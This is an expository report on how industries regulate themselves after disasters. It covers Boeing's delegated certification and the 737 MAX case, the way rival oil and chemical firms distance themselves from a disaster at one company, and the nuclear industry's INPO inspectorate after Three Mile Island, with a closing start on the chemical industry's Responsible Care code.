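1. The FAA authorises the company to run a certification unit.
2. Boeing selects employees for the unit, known as authorised representatives. They represent the FAA when they check a design, but Boeing pays them and Boeing managers supervise them. A separate FAA office oversees the unit.
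3. For each new model, the FAA decides which checks to keep for itself and which to leave to the unit.
4. Boeing's engineers design a system and analyse how it could fail. For delegated work, a representative checks it against the regulations and approves it.
5. The FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design as a whole.
6. Each finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. The FAA can let the unit issue these as well.

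The House committee reported that in June 2013 Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

After a test flight in June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Boeing colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted these concerns, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. At least four representatives also knew about the 10-second simulator result and never reported it. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017.

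### Whether delegation was at fault

The case for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know a new aircraft better than any outsider, and that a large programme involves thousands of individual checks. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing that doing all the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's practice, and his figures are for ending delegation altogether. Taking back only the most safety-critical decisions would cost much less. Supporters can also point out that flying became much safer during the two decades before the crashes, while the FAA was delegating heavily.

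Critics object that representatives can't be independent of the company that employs them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of responding representatives perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much. Both surveys measure perceptions, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. But Boeing ran the first survey and had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

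The MCAS episode partly supports each side. Boeing's representatives had the expertise, since they identified both the single-sensor problem and the danger of repeated activation before the FAA certified the plane. But that information did not reach the regulator. The committee conceded that not all of the representatives' omissions broke FAA rules.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. FAA officials, not Boeing's representatives, approved the removal of MCAS from the manual. They also let Boeing omit a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts after the company argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. The committee documented cases on Boeing aircraft in which FAA managers sided with the company against their own technical experts, so adding FAA engineers would not have helped if managers overruled them too.

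### The 2020 law and the return of powers

Congress kept delegation but tightened it through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020. The act requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects for its unit and to give them advisers within the agency. Supervisors who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate decisions on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

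The law also set a two-year deadline, after which the FAA could not certify new airliners without a modern alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX when the deadline arrived in December 2022. Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

In February 2024, an expert panel created by the law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. Retaliation was still possible, for example through decisions on pay.

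The FAA stopped Boeing issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX planes in 2019, and for individual 787s in 2022 because of production problems. In September 2025 it restored part of this power, with Boeing and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks, according to the FAA (2025). It restored the rest in July 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had found comparable production quality over eight months whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates, and that its inspectors could now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

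That comparison is reasonable evidence about final checks, although Boeing had a strong incentive to be careful while it lasted. It has little bearing on how a system like MCAS gets approved because, as Airways pointed out, the power returned to Boeing covers individual aircraft and not their design. The FAA had never closed Boeing's certification unit, and in May 2025 it renewed the unit's authority for three years.

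### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The alleged deception concerned information that the agency used to set pilot training, so a conviction would not have settled whether the design was safe.

The department agreed to defer the prosecution. Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts and accepted a settlement of about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor, partly because they had concluded that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it, a view close to a rogue-actor account.

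One of the two employees was Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, who had asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual. In 2016 messages reported by The Phnom Penh Post and others, he described the software as "running rampant" in a simulator. A grand jury indicted him for fraud in October 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after less than two hours of deliberation. No other individual stood trial over the crashes.

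The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove Forkner's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But even if he misled the FAA, Boeing's own records make it hard to treat him as a rogue. His managers had made avoiding simulator training a design objective of the whole MAX programme, and in September 2016 the company gave his team an award for helping to secure the lighter training requirement.

The victims' families fought the settlement because the department had negotiated it without consulting them. In February 2020, the department had told a representative of the families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, an error it later blamed on internal miscommunication. The judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the families were legally crime victims but that he had no power to change the agreement.

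The agreement's three-year term was about to end when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight in January 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* states that in May the department found Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty in July. O'Connor rejected the deal in December, objecting to the court's limited role and to a diversity provision for selecting a monitor.

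The next deal, a non-prosecution agreement of May 2025, was easier on Boeing. The company avoided a conviction and promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Fortune (2025) reports that Boeing could also choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case that November because he thought he had no authority to refuse. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes him as writing that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

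The families appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that the department had not violated the families' rights over the new deal, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the agreement.

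In February 2026 the Supreme Court declined to block a suit in which the Southwest pilots' union accuses Boeing of giving false assurances about the MAX during contract negotiations, according to Law360's *The Boeing Company, Petitioner v. Southwest Airline Pilots Association*.

Boeing no longer blames the Ethiopian crew in court. In 2021 it accepted liability for the crash in an agreement with most of the families, who gave up their claims to punitive damages. *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan heard the company accept full responsibility in a public courtroom in August 2026. Her husband died on the flight, and her name is on the failed appeal.

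## How rival firms share the damage and keep their distance

After a disaster, competitors often try to distance themselves from the firm involved, much as a company does when it blames an employee. They do this because investors, customers and legislators may otherwise punish the whole industry.

### Why outsiders blame the whole industry

In 2002 the management researchers Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource that many people use and nobody owns, such as a fishery. Each boat keeps everything it catches, but the whole fleet suffers when the stock shrinks. Similarly, a chemical company that spends less on safety keeps the savings, while its competitors bear part of the loss if its plant blows up.

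Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), give several reasons why the loss spreads to rival firms. The US government could not tell which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged them all a fee to pay for the clean-up. Campaigners with little inside information may choose a target almost arbitrarily. For example, protesters singled out Nike and Starbucks, although conditions at their suppliers were no worse than at their rivals'. Even a regulator that can tell firms apart may find it easier to write one rule for everyone, so a good safety record doesn't guarantee an exemption.

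King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that polls showed favourable opinion of the chemical industry falling from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between individual companies. After the Exxon Valdez spill, an executive at Amoco, a rival oil company, complained that his company would "have to live with the sins of our brothers".

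### How large the spillovers are

Most researchers measure spillovers through share prices. They estimate how a rival company's shares usually move with the market, then check whether the shares did worse than expected in the days after an accident. A shortfall suggests that investors expect the rival to lose customers or face costlier regulation.

Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found that electric utilities' shares lost value overall after Three Mile Island. Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found the same for chemical companies other than Union Carbide after Bhopal. Those that had already disclosed more about their environmental performance lost less. Investors may have taken disclosure as a sign that a company was prepared for stricter rules, but companies that disclose more may also differ in other ways.

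Barnett and King studied accidents smaller than Bhopal, which they left out as too extreme. They followed the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. The company responsible lost about 1 per cent of its expected value on average. Other companies in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15 per cent after an accident with an average number of injuries, and a further 0.83 per cent if an employee died.

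Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch about 0.3 per cent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989 the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and from 1990 it was negligible. The pre-Bhopal figure is the least certain, because only about 4 per cent of the observations date from that period.

Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests in 2015. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) estimate that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' annual sales by 34.6 per cent and lowered what buyers thought their vehicles were worth by an average of $2,057. Both figures depend on a model of what buyers would otherwise have done. An earlier version of the paper put the loss of US sales at BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart at about 105,000 vehicles, worth $5.2 billion.

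A scandal at one firm can be evidence about others that use similar technology and face similar pressures, so buyers who became suspicious of other German cars may have been justified. In 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle US allegations that its diesels also contained defeat devices.

### When rivals gain

A disaster can also send customers to competitors. Some people who would have bought a Volkswagen chose another German car, which offset part of the other German carmakers' losses. But the damage to German carmakers' reputation outweighed this gain, and buyers were also turning away from diesels. Japanese and American carmakers could attract former Volkswagen customers without sharing that reputation.

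Whether a rival gains depends on how easily customers can switch and whether they blame one firm or all similar firms. American households in 1979 usually could not choose their electricity supplier, so other utilities had few customers to win from Metropolitan Edison. Even where customers can switch, rivals may lose. Barnett and King cite a 1985 finding by Jarrell and Peltzman that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall.

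### The oil executives before Congress

The best-known attempt to isolate a guilty firm came on 15 June 2010, eight weeks after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, while oil was still flowing into the Gulf of Mexico. The heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell's American subsidiary sat beside Lamar McKay, the chairman of BP America, at a House subcommittee hearing. President Obama had already ordered a six-month halt to work on all 33 deepwater rigs in the Gulf, whichever company was using them. The subcommittee's chairman, Ed Markey, also wanted to remove the limit on oil companies' liability for spills.

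ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called the blowout "a dramatic departure from the industry norm in deepwater drilling", according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce transcript *Drilling Down on America's Energy Future* (2013). He contrasted BP's well with 14,000 other deepwater wells that companies had drilled successfully. The Press Herald quotes him as saying, "We would not have drilled the well the way they did."

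John Watson of Chevron said an internal review after the accident had confirmed that his company's practices were safe. Marvin Odum of Shell described his company's multiple barriers inside wells and round-the-clock remote monitoring. James Mulva of ConocoPhillips was more cautious in his opening statement, saying his company was not in a position to know what had gone wrong. But all four executives insisted that they would not have made the mistakes that led to the explosion, as Broder reported in *Oil Executives Break Ranks in Testimony* (2010).

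The rogue actor in this account was a company, BP. If BP had departed from sound practice, the other companies could argue that they should be allowed to keep drilling. Watson said that responsible deepwater development must continue, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill* (2010) describes the executives as trying to stave off new limits on drilling, new regulations and higher taxes.

Members of the subcommittee had prepared an answer by obtaining the five companies' plans for responding to a spill in the Gulf. They found that the same contractor, the Response Group, had written all five. Markey said the plans were 90 per cent identical. Four of them covered the protection of walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. ExxonMobil's and ConocoPhillips's plans, like BP's, listed a technical expert who had died in 2005.

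Henry Waxman, who chaired the full committee, read out BP's and ExxonMobil's instructions for a blowout that the operator could not control. Both were to activate the response plan and assemble a team of experts, and apart from the company's name the wording was almost identical. The companies also relied on the same clean-up contractor and the same stock of chemical dispersant in Mississippi. ExxonMobil claimed in its plan that it could handle more than 150,000 barrels a day, and BP claimed 250,000. At the time of the hearing, BP was capturing about 15,000 barrels a day from a leak of perhaps 40,000.

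Bart Stupak, who led the committee's investigations, noted that ExxonMobil's plan had 40 pages on dealing with the media, nine on removing oil and five on protecting natural resources. The company had drafted 13 press releases in advance. It had also prepared an answer for staff to give if reporters asked about criminal charges, "This was clearly an accident."

Tillerson admitted that the plan's references to walruses and a dead expert were embarrassing. He said the walruses came from a wider study of marine mammals, and that regulations prescribed much of the plan's content. Watson also pointed to the regulator's guidelines. Tillerson conceded that the industry was "not well equipped" to deal with major spills, according to Courthouse News. Joe Barton, the committee's senior Republican, agreed that a standard 500-page document was inadequate, but argued that the companies had the expertise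 and the incentive to produce something better.

The executives had claimed that they would have prevented the blowout and that they were better prepared for a spill than BP. The plans were strong evidence against the second claim but had little bearing on the first, because a company can design wells carefully and still buy a poor response plan. The day before the hearing, Waxman and Stupak had themselves published a letter describing a series of risky shortcuts by BP, which helped the rivals' case.

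In January 2011, the presidential commission on the spill cast doubt on the first claim. It concluded that the causes were systemic and could produce another such disaster unless industry practices and government policies changed. Besides BP's mistakes, it found serious failures by Halliburton and Transocean, two contractors that worked for oil companies throughout the industry.

### When a denial backfires

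In *When Will a Brand Scandal Spill Over, and How Should Competitors Respond?* (2006), Michelle Roehm and Alice Tybout found that a scandal is more likely to damage another brand when consumers see the two brands as similar. A denial helped a competitor that consumers had already begun to suspect. Without that suspicion, a denial worsened their opinion of the competitor, perhaps because it led them to connect the competitor with the scandal.

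By this reasoning, the oil companies had grounds to speak in June 2010, because the drilling halt already applied to them and legislators were openly accusing them. Broder notes that they had said nothing publicly about the spill for nearly two months. But the experiments were about consumers' opinions of brands, and consumers rarely see a brand's internal documents. Legislators could compare the companies' statements with their spill plans, and The Independent judged that the comparison undermined the companies' attempt to look different from BP.

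### Keeping apart or joining a common defence

A rival's interests often conflict with those of the company that had the disaster. After Bhopal, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Describing a disaster as an industry problem helps the guilty company, because its failings look less unusual and its competitors have a reason to help with the defence. But a competitor with a better record would prefer outsiders to notice the difference.

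However, a company can distance itself from its rivals only if outsiders can check its claims. *Managing Industry Reputation* (Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma, 2008) describes a tension between protecting the industry's reputation and competing for a better one than rivals have. A company that criticises its rivals may gain customers, but it also gives legislators evidence for stricter rules that will apply to it too. Tillerson's admission about spills had this drawback.

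Joining a common defence lets firms pool the cost of lobbying, advertising and new equipment. It may also improve the worst performers, whose next accident would hurt everyone. But a careful firm that joins lends its reputation to careless ones. King and Lenox warn that a common code can become a "smoke screen", because it makes firms that would have responded differently to public pressure look alike.

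Firms can also do both. Five weeks after the hearing, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced that they would jointly build a $1 billion system for containing deepwater blowouts, and the industry later set up its own safety centre.

### Whether a common code reduces spillover

Barnett and King's results are some evidence that a common defence works. In late 1989, American companies adopted the Responsible Care code, which the industry's trade association made a condition of membership. The drop in spillovers came just after that. Before the code, an accident at a member of the association hurt other companies' shares more than an accident at a non-member did, but this extra damage disappeared afterwards.

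When another company had an accident, members' shares were no better protected than those of non-members. Each member was in effect limiting the damage that its own accidents did to the rest of the industry.

Barnett and King suggest that the code worked by making chemical plants more familiar. Companies gave thousands of plant tours and told local officials about their safety measures, so a later accident may have been less surprising. But they did not measure how much any company communicated. Earlier research found that members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, so the code may have reassured investors without making the plants cleaner.

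Another possible explanation is that investors thought further accidents were less likely to bring new rules after Congress ordered the federal safety standard for chemical processes in 1990. This could explain a general fall in spillovers, but it does not explain as well why the change was greater for accidents at members' plants. Barnett and King also tested whether fading memories of Bhopal explained the change, and found no significant effect.

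If non-members benefit as much as members, a company could save money by staying out of a self-regulation programme. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on chemical companies to study why they join anyway. The evidence was more consistent with companies joining to keep a generally useful programme alive than with their joining for benefits only members could get. This motive is easiest to understand in a very large company. King and Lenox argue that DuPont had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it would benefit from joining even if smaller firms contributed nothing.

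Companies with poor safety records also have a reason to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, if membership makes them look as safe as DuPont. Membership would identify the safer companies only if careless firms lost more than they gained by joining and an independent auditor checked compliance. The programme began without outside certification, so investors and neighbours could not tell from membership alone which plants were safe.

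## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, other American utilities that owned reactors had little hope of dissociating themselves from the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison. The government had stopped licensing new reactors for any company, and few outsiders could tell a well-run plant from a badly run one. The utilities instead paid for a shared inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every member's plants.

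### What the founders feared

In a speech that autumn, *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, John Selby, head of the Michigan utility Consumers Power, said it had been obvious at once that nuclear power "was on trial, probably for its life". In April 1979 the utilities formed a committee of eight senior executives to direct their response. An industry working group then recommended a permanent institute that would set standards for running plants, evaluate plants against them and accredit training.

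Selby also worried about too much regulation. He feared that a few important remedies would get lost among many "do something" measures, and he thought regulators contributed less to real safety than the utilities did. Pre-empting regulation was therefore probably part of the motive, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) brought in new rules anyway.

In October 1979 the Kemeny Commission, formally the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, told the nuclear industry to "dramatically change its attitudes toward safety and regulations". The commission said that complying with regulations would not guarantee safety, so the industry should also "set and police its own standards of excellence" and pay for independent evaluations. It called for the industry to collect and share operating experience from every plant. Such sharing might have got the earlier warnings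 about emergency cooling to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The commission suggested the "recently created" INPO as a possible vehicle. The utilities had therefore planned the institute before the commission recommended it, though they formally founded it only in December. The commission wanted self-regulation in addition to strict government standards.

### Why utilities paid for each other's accidents

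The Price-Anderson Act limited the industry's liability and gave utilities a financial stake in each other's safety. Each reactor owner buys private insurance, which paid evacuees' expenses after Three Mile Island. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the owners contribute to the rest, up to a fixed amount per reactor, but they do not have to set the money aside beforehand. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the total cover at about $660 million and concluded that raising the owners' contributions would give them more reason to install safety systems quickly.

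Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with producing INPO. It is probably not the full explanation, because in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for an accident elsewhere, far less than the owner would lose if the government closed its plant.

Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, warned other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The regulation scholar Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from this idea. Rees writes that each utility acted in isolation until the accident. Afterwards, the utilities accepted common obligations and put pressure on any company that neglected them, which Rees calls communitarian regulation.

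Taylor and Wolak (2012) point out in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that the threat of closing all reactors after an accident was credible because electricity can come from other fuels. A government cannot close all its banks after a financial crisis, so banks have less reason to police each other.

### How INPO puts pressure on a plant

INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) and *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describe the system in detail. The second is a chapter by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, which was considering INPO as a model for offshore oil.

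INPO inspects each site about every two years with a team of up to 20 people. About a third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks, then spends two weeks on site watching the plant's staff at work and its control-room crews in a simulator. It judges the plant against objectives that INPO writes with the industry's help and that often go beyond what the law requires.

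Afterwards the utility receives a written list of strengths and weaknesses and must explain how it will correct the weaknesses. The next team checks whether it has done so. INPO also gives the chief executive a confidential rating, from 1 for an excellent plant to 5 for one whose safety margin is substantially reduced. Around 2010, about 40 per cent of plants had a 1 and most of the others had a 2, while 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4.

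Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a closed room and shows them every plant's rating. An executive whose plant is rated 4 must explain it on the spot. One executive told Rees that the list "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment". At a larger dinner, INPO names and congratulates only the plants rated 1.

The ratings also affect what utilities pay for insurance. Besides their liability cover, utilities insure their own plants against damage and lost production through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company. Its staff can read the ratings at INPO's office, and it charges less for the plants with the best ratings. A utility that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight and risk losing its cover. Selby had expected from the beginning that insurance would make it hard for utilities to refuse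 to join a voluntary institute.

If a company still resists, INPO can take the matter to its board and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, but the NRC does, and INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any defect reportable under federal rules.

This system took years to develop. INPO introduced its overall assessments of plants in 1983 and later converted them to numbers. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, recalls in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that some members challenged the institute during its first five years, and that a review by senior executives then gave it more authority.

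### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, resisted INPO for about three years. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent the utility's board a 12-page history of the dispute. Austin, a senior executive at the utility, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin 1988).

INPO found in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. It returned early, in December 1985, rated the plant 5 and told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Managers reacted defensively. The NRC was also dissatisfied, and its chairman met the chief executive privately in November 1986, after INPO had inspected again and improved the rating to 4.

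In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the plant's control-room crews more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct and, when that had no effect, went to the NRC. Their report led the NRC to order the reactors shut on 31 March 1987. Victor Stello had led the NRC's inspection office after Three Mile Island and was now its executive director. He wrote in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) that investigators had confirmed reports of operators sleeping or leaving the control area unattended.

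INPO's influence grew after the shutdown. At the company's request, it formed a panel of five industry advisers. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of the board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but any improvements were unlikely to last without fundamental changes at headquarters. The next month INPO rated the plant 5 again. The company maintained that the trouble was confined to Peach Bottom, and pointed to its newer Limerick plant, which was doing well.

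In December INPO gained access to the company's interviews with staff, which the company's chief operating officer had at first refused. The interviews included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time, and other reports of video games and rubber-band fights. Pate wrote to the board that the company had punished shift staff and plant managers but apparently nobody at headquarters, and that it was telling its operators they were "the scapegoats". The company had given something close to a rogue-actor account, and INPO responded with a system account.

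Pate also asked the company to show his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According to Taylor and Wolak, the board then forced the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms. The NRC (1988) also imposed its largest fine to date on a utility.

INPO helped force out the executives of the company that ran Peach Bottom only after the government had closed the plant and the company needed permission to restart it, although INPO's supporters cite the case as proof of its power. INPO had identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but its inspections did not change how the company was run. In Pate's chronology, the plant was still operating more than a year after it first received a rating of 5, and the NRC acted on what the General Electric engineers reported. This conflicts with the account of the Deepwater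 Horizon commission, which credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown and stated that a rating of 5 triggers one.

### Whether INPO made reactors safer

American reactors improved greatly after INPO began work. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year and produced 63 per cent of what it could have generated at full power. By 2007 most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and the median plant produced more than 91 per cent. Workers' collective radiation dose and industrial accident rate had each fallen to about a seventh of the earlier level.

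These are INPO's own figures, and some are better evidence of safety than others. Emergency shutdowns matter because they put extreme stress on equipment, which raises the risk of a serious accident. Output is weaker evidence of safety. For example, utilities began to refuel their reactors every 18 months instead of every 12, which increases output but doesn't necessarily make a plant safer.

*Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) modelled how long reactors ran before an unplanned outage. The risk fell after Three Mile Island, and fell most at the plants where it had been highest. But the NRC tightened its rules and watched plants more closely in the same period. Every utility with a reactor also joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members.

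Other changes may also have helped. Operators gained experience, and the number of companies running reactors fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25 in 2012, which spread the larger companies' methods. From the late 1980s, some state regulators let utilities earn more when their reactors ran more of the time.

Around the year 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that had to sell their electricity in competitive markets. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at those reactors with the change at reactors still under price regulation. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, although critics had expected the new owners to cut corners. Hausman argues that an owner who loses large profits whenever a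 plant stops will take better care of it. Both groups of reactors belonged to INPO throughout, so membership cannot explain the difference.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis after correcting what they considered errors in data and method. They found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. The sales may therefore have contributed little, and they cannot explain improvements that came before them.

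INPO probably helped make plants safer, because it addressed a known cause of Three Mile Island, the failure to pass warnings from one plant to another. Nobody has convincingly measured how much it helped. In a summary of her research, Hausman (2014) warns that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly. She adds that profit encourages safety only if a strong regulator can shut an unsafe plant. INPO's peer pressure also depends on having such a regulator.

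### Secrecy and independence

Because INPO keeps its ratings confidential, people who live near a plant cannot find out how it scored, and outside researchers cannot test whether poor ratings predict trouble.

INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry, but Rees read dozens of them and found the wording restrained and tactful. Chief executives were nervous about written criticism, and the inspectors were holding back. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of the institute, said this made discussions more candid. Pate's letter supports Ellis's claim, since Pate marked it private and it is much blunter than the reports Rees described. Candour is a weaker reason to withhold ratings that are decades old.

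Critics also object that the industry pays for its own inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial and whether it has inspected some plants rigorously enough. INPO's founders considered a board of outsiders but decided that utilities would not accept its authority. Utility executives make up the board instead, and outsiders mainly sit on an advisory council.

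INPO's defenders can reply that each utility wants the others inspected strictly, because it would suffer from their accidents. That incentive works well against one careless company, but it is less reassuring when most plants share a weakness, because the executives on INPO's board would then be voting for a costly repair to their own plants.

The NRC's reliance on INPO is another concern. Taylor and Wolak report that some commentators think the NRC leaves much of its oversight to INPO and often adopts its standards. Training is the clearest example. A board that INPO supports accredits the utilities' training programmes, and the NRC checks each year that the process meets its training rule.

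This arrangement resembles Boeing's delegated certification and is justified by a similar argument from expertise. But Boeing's representatives checked their own employer's designs, whereas at most two of the five people who decide on a training programme come from nuclear utilities.

### The corroded reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years. INPO, which inspected plants about every two years, missed it, and so did the NRC, which had let the owner postpone a shutdown needed to check the lid for cracks.

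INPO calls Davis-Besse a defining moment for the industry and attributes it partly to a poor safety culture, meaning that managers and staff did not put safety first. Later in 2002 it told all plants to discuss the case with their managers and to investigate abnormal conditions they could not readily explain. In 2003 it began sending specialist teams to look for this kind of corrosion at similar reactors, and in 2005 it added principles of safety culture to its inspection standards. INPO says every American plant had acted on its recommendations by 2007.

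This response is good evidence that INPO can spread a lesson after a failure, but it does not answer the criticism that the institute failed to catch the problem. Government inspectors did no better, as INPO's defenders can fairly say. But one reason for having two inspectorates is that one may notice what the other misses, and at Davis-Besse neither caught the problem in time. A reactor with a corroding lid can also run for years without an emergency shutdown, so emergency shutdowns, the indicator that INPO's supporters often cite, give little warning of this type of failure.

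### Fewer government inspections

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor oversight and reduce "unnecessary burdens". The commission approved the main changes on 25 March 2026. These changes, together with savings from 2025 and others planned for security, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency justified the changes partly by citing the plants' improved performance since 2000.

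The NRC is keeping its resident inspectors. But it will hold its main engineering inspection only every three years, according to *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Inspections of how a plant finds and corrects its own problems will also take place every three years instead of every two, with teams of two instead of four. NRC staff had noted that these inspections produced the most findings.

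INPO has become part of the case for these cuts. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended them by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes him as calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

Before the vote, Nilsen reported critics' warnings in *Trump has undermined the agency*. One critic, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane, said the United States no longer had an independent regulator and pointed to Japan, where self-inspections had overlooked safety problems before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, replied that inspections in areas such as security and radiation protection rarely found much because the plants had good practices. An unnamed NRC staff member said inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed.

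A lack of findings may mean that a plant is well run, or that its managers prepare carefully because they expect an inspector. The record the NRC cites also comes from years when both the NRC and INPO were inspecting plants, so it cannot show how well INPO would do if the NRC were less active.

INPO's own role has not changed much. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Gallier (2026) in *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* that the institute still talks regularly with the NRC's leaders. It has about 300 staff and 60 people on loan, and now monitors plants' data continuously between visits. Just under 70 per cent of its stations need only the lowest level of attention, and INPO wants to raise that share to 90 per cent by 2030.

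INPO may find it harder to recruit new reactor companies. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. Oklo hoped to join within the year, while Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. A company that stays out can free-ride on the reputation that INPO's members pay to protect, and an accident at its reactor could still damage all the members.

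Insurers may eventually push these companies to join INPO, since insurers consult its standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor. Companies that apply for a conventional NRC licence will also have to meet the training rule. But some developers are seeking approval from the Department of Energy instead, and Place said in January that INPO had not decided what to do about their reactors.

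## The chemical industry's Responsible Care code after Bhopal

Unlike INPO, Responsible Care has never included every company in its industry, so researchers have been able to check whether its members polluted less and had fewer accidents than other chemical companies.

### From Canada to the United States

The code began in 1979 as a one-page statement of good intentions by the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association. It required little at first, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's *Responsible Care* (2004). No company had to sign, and only about a dozen had agreed to by 1983. Some others held back because their lawyers feared that, after an accident, a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had taken proper care.

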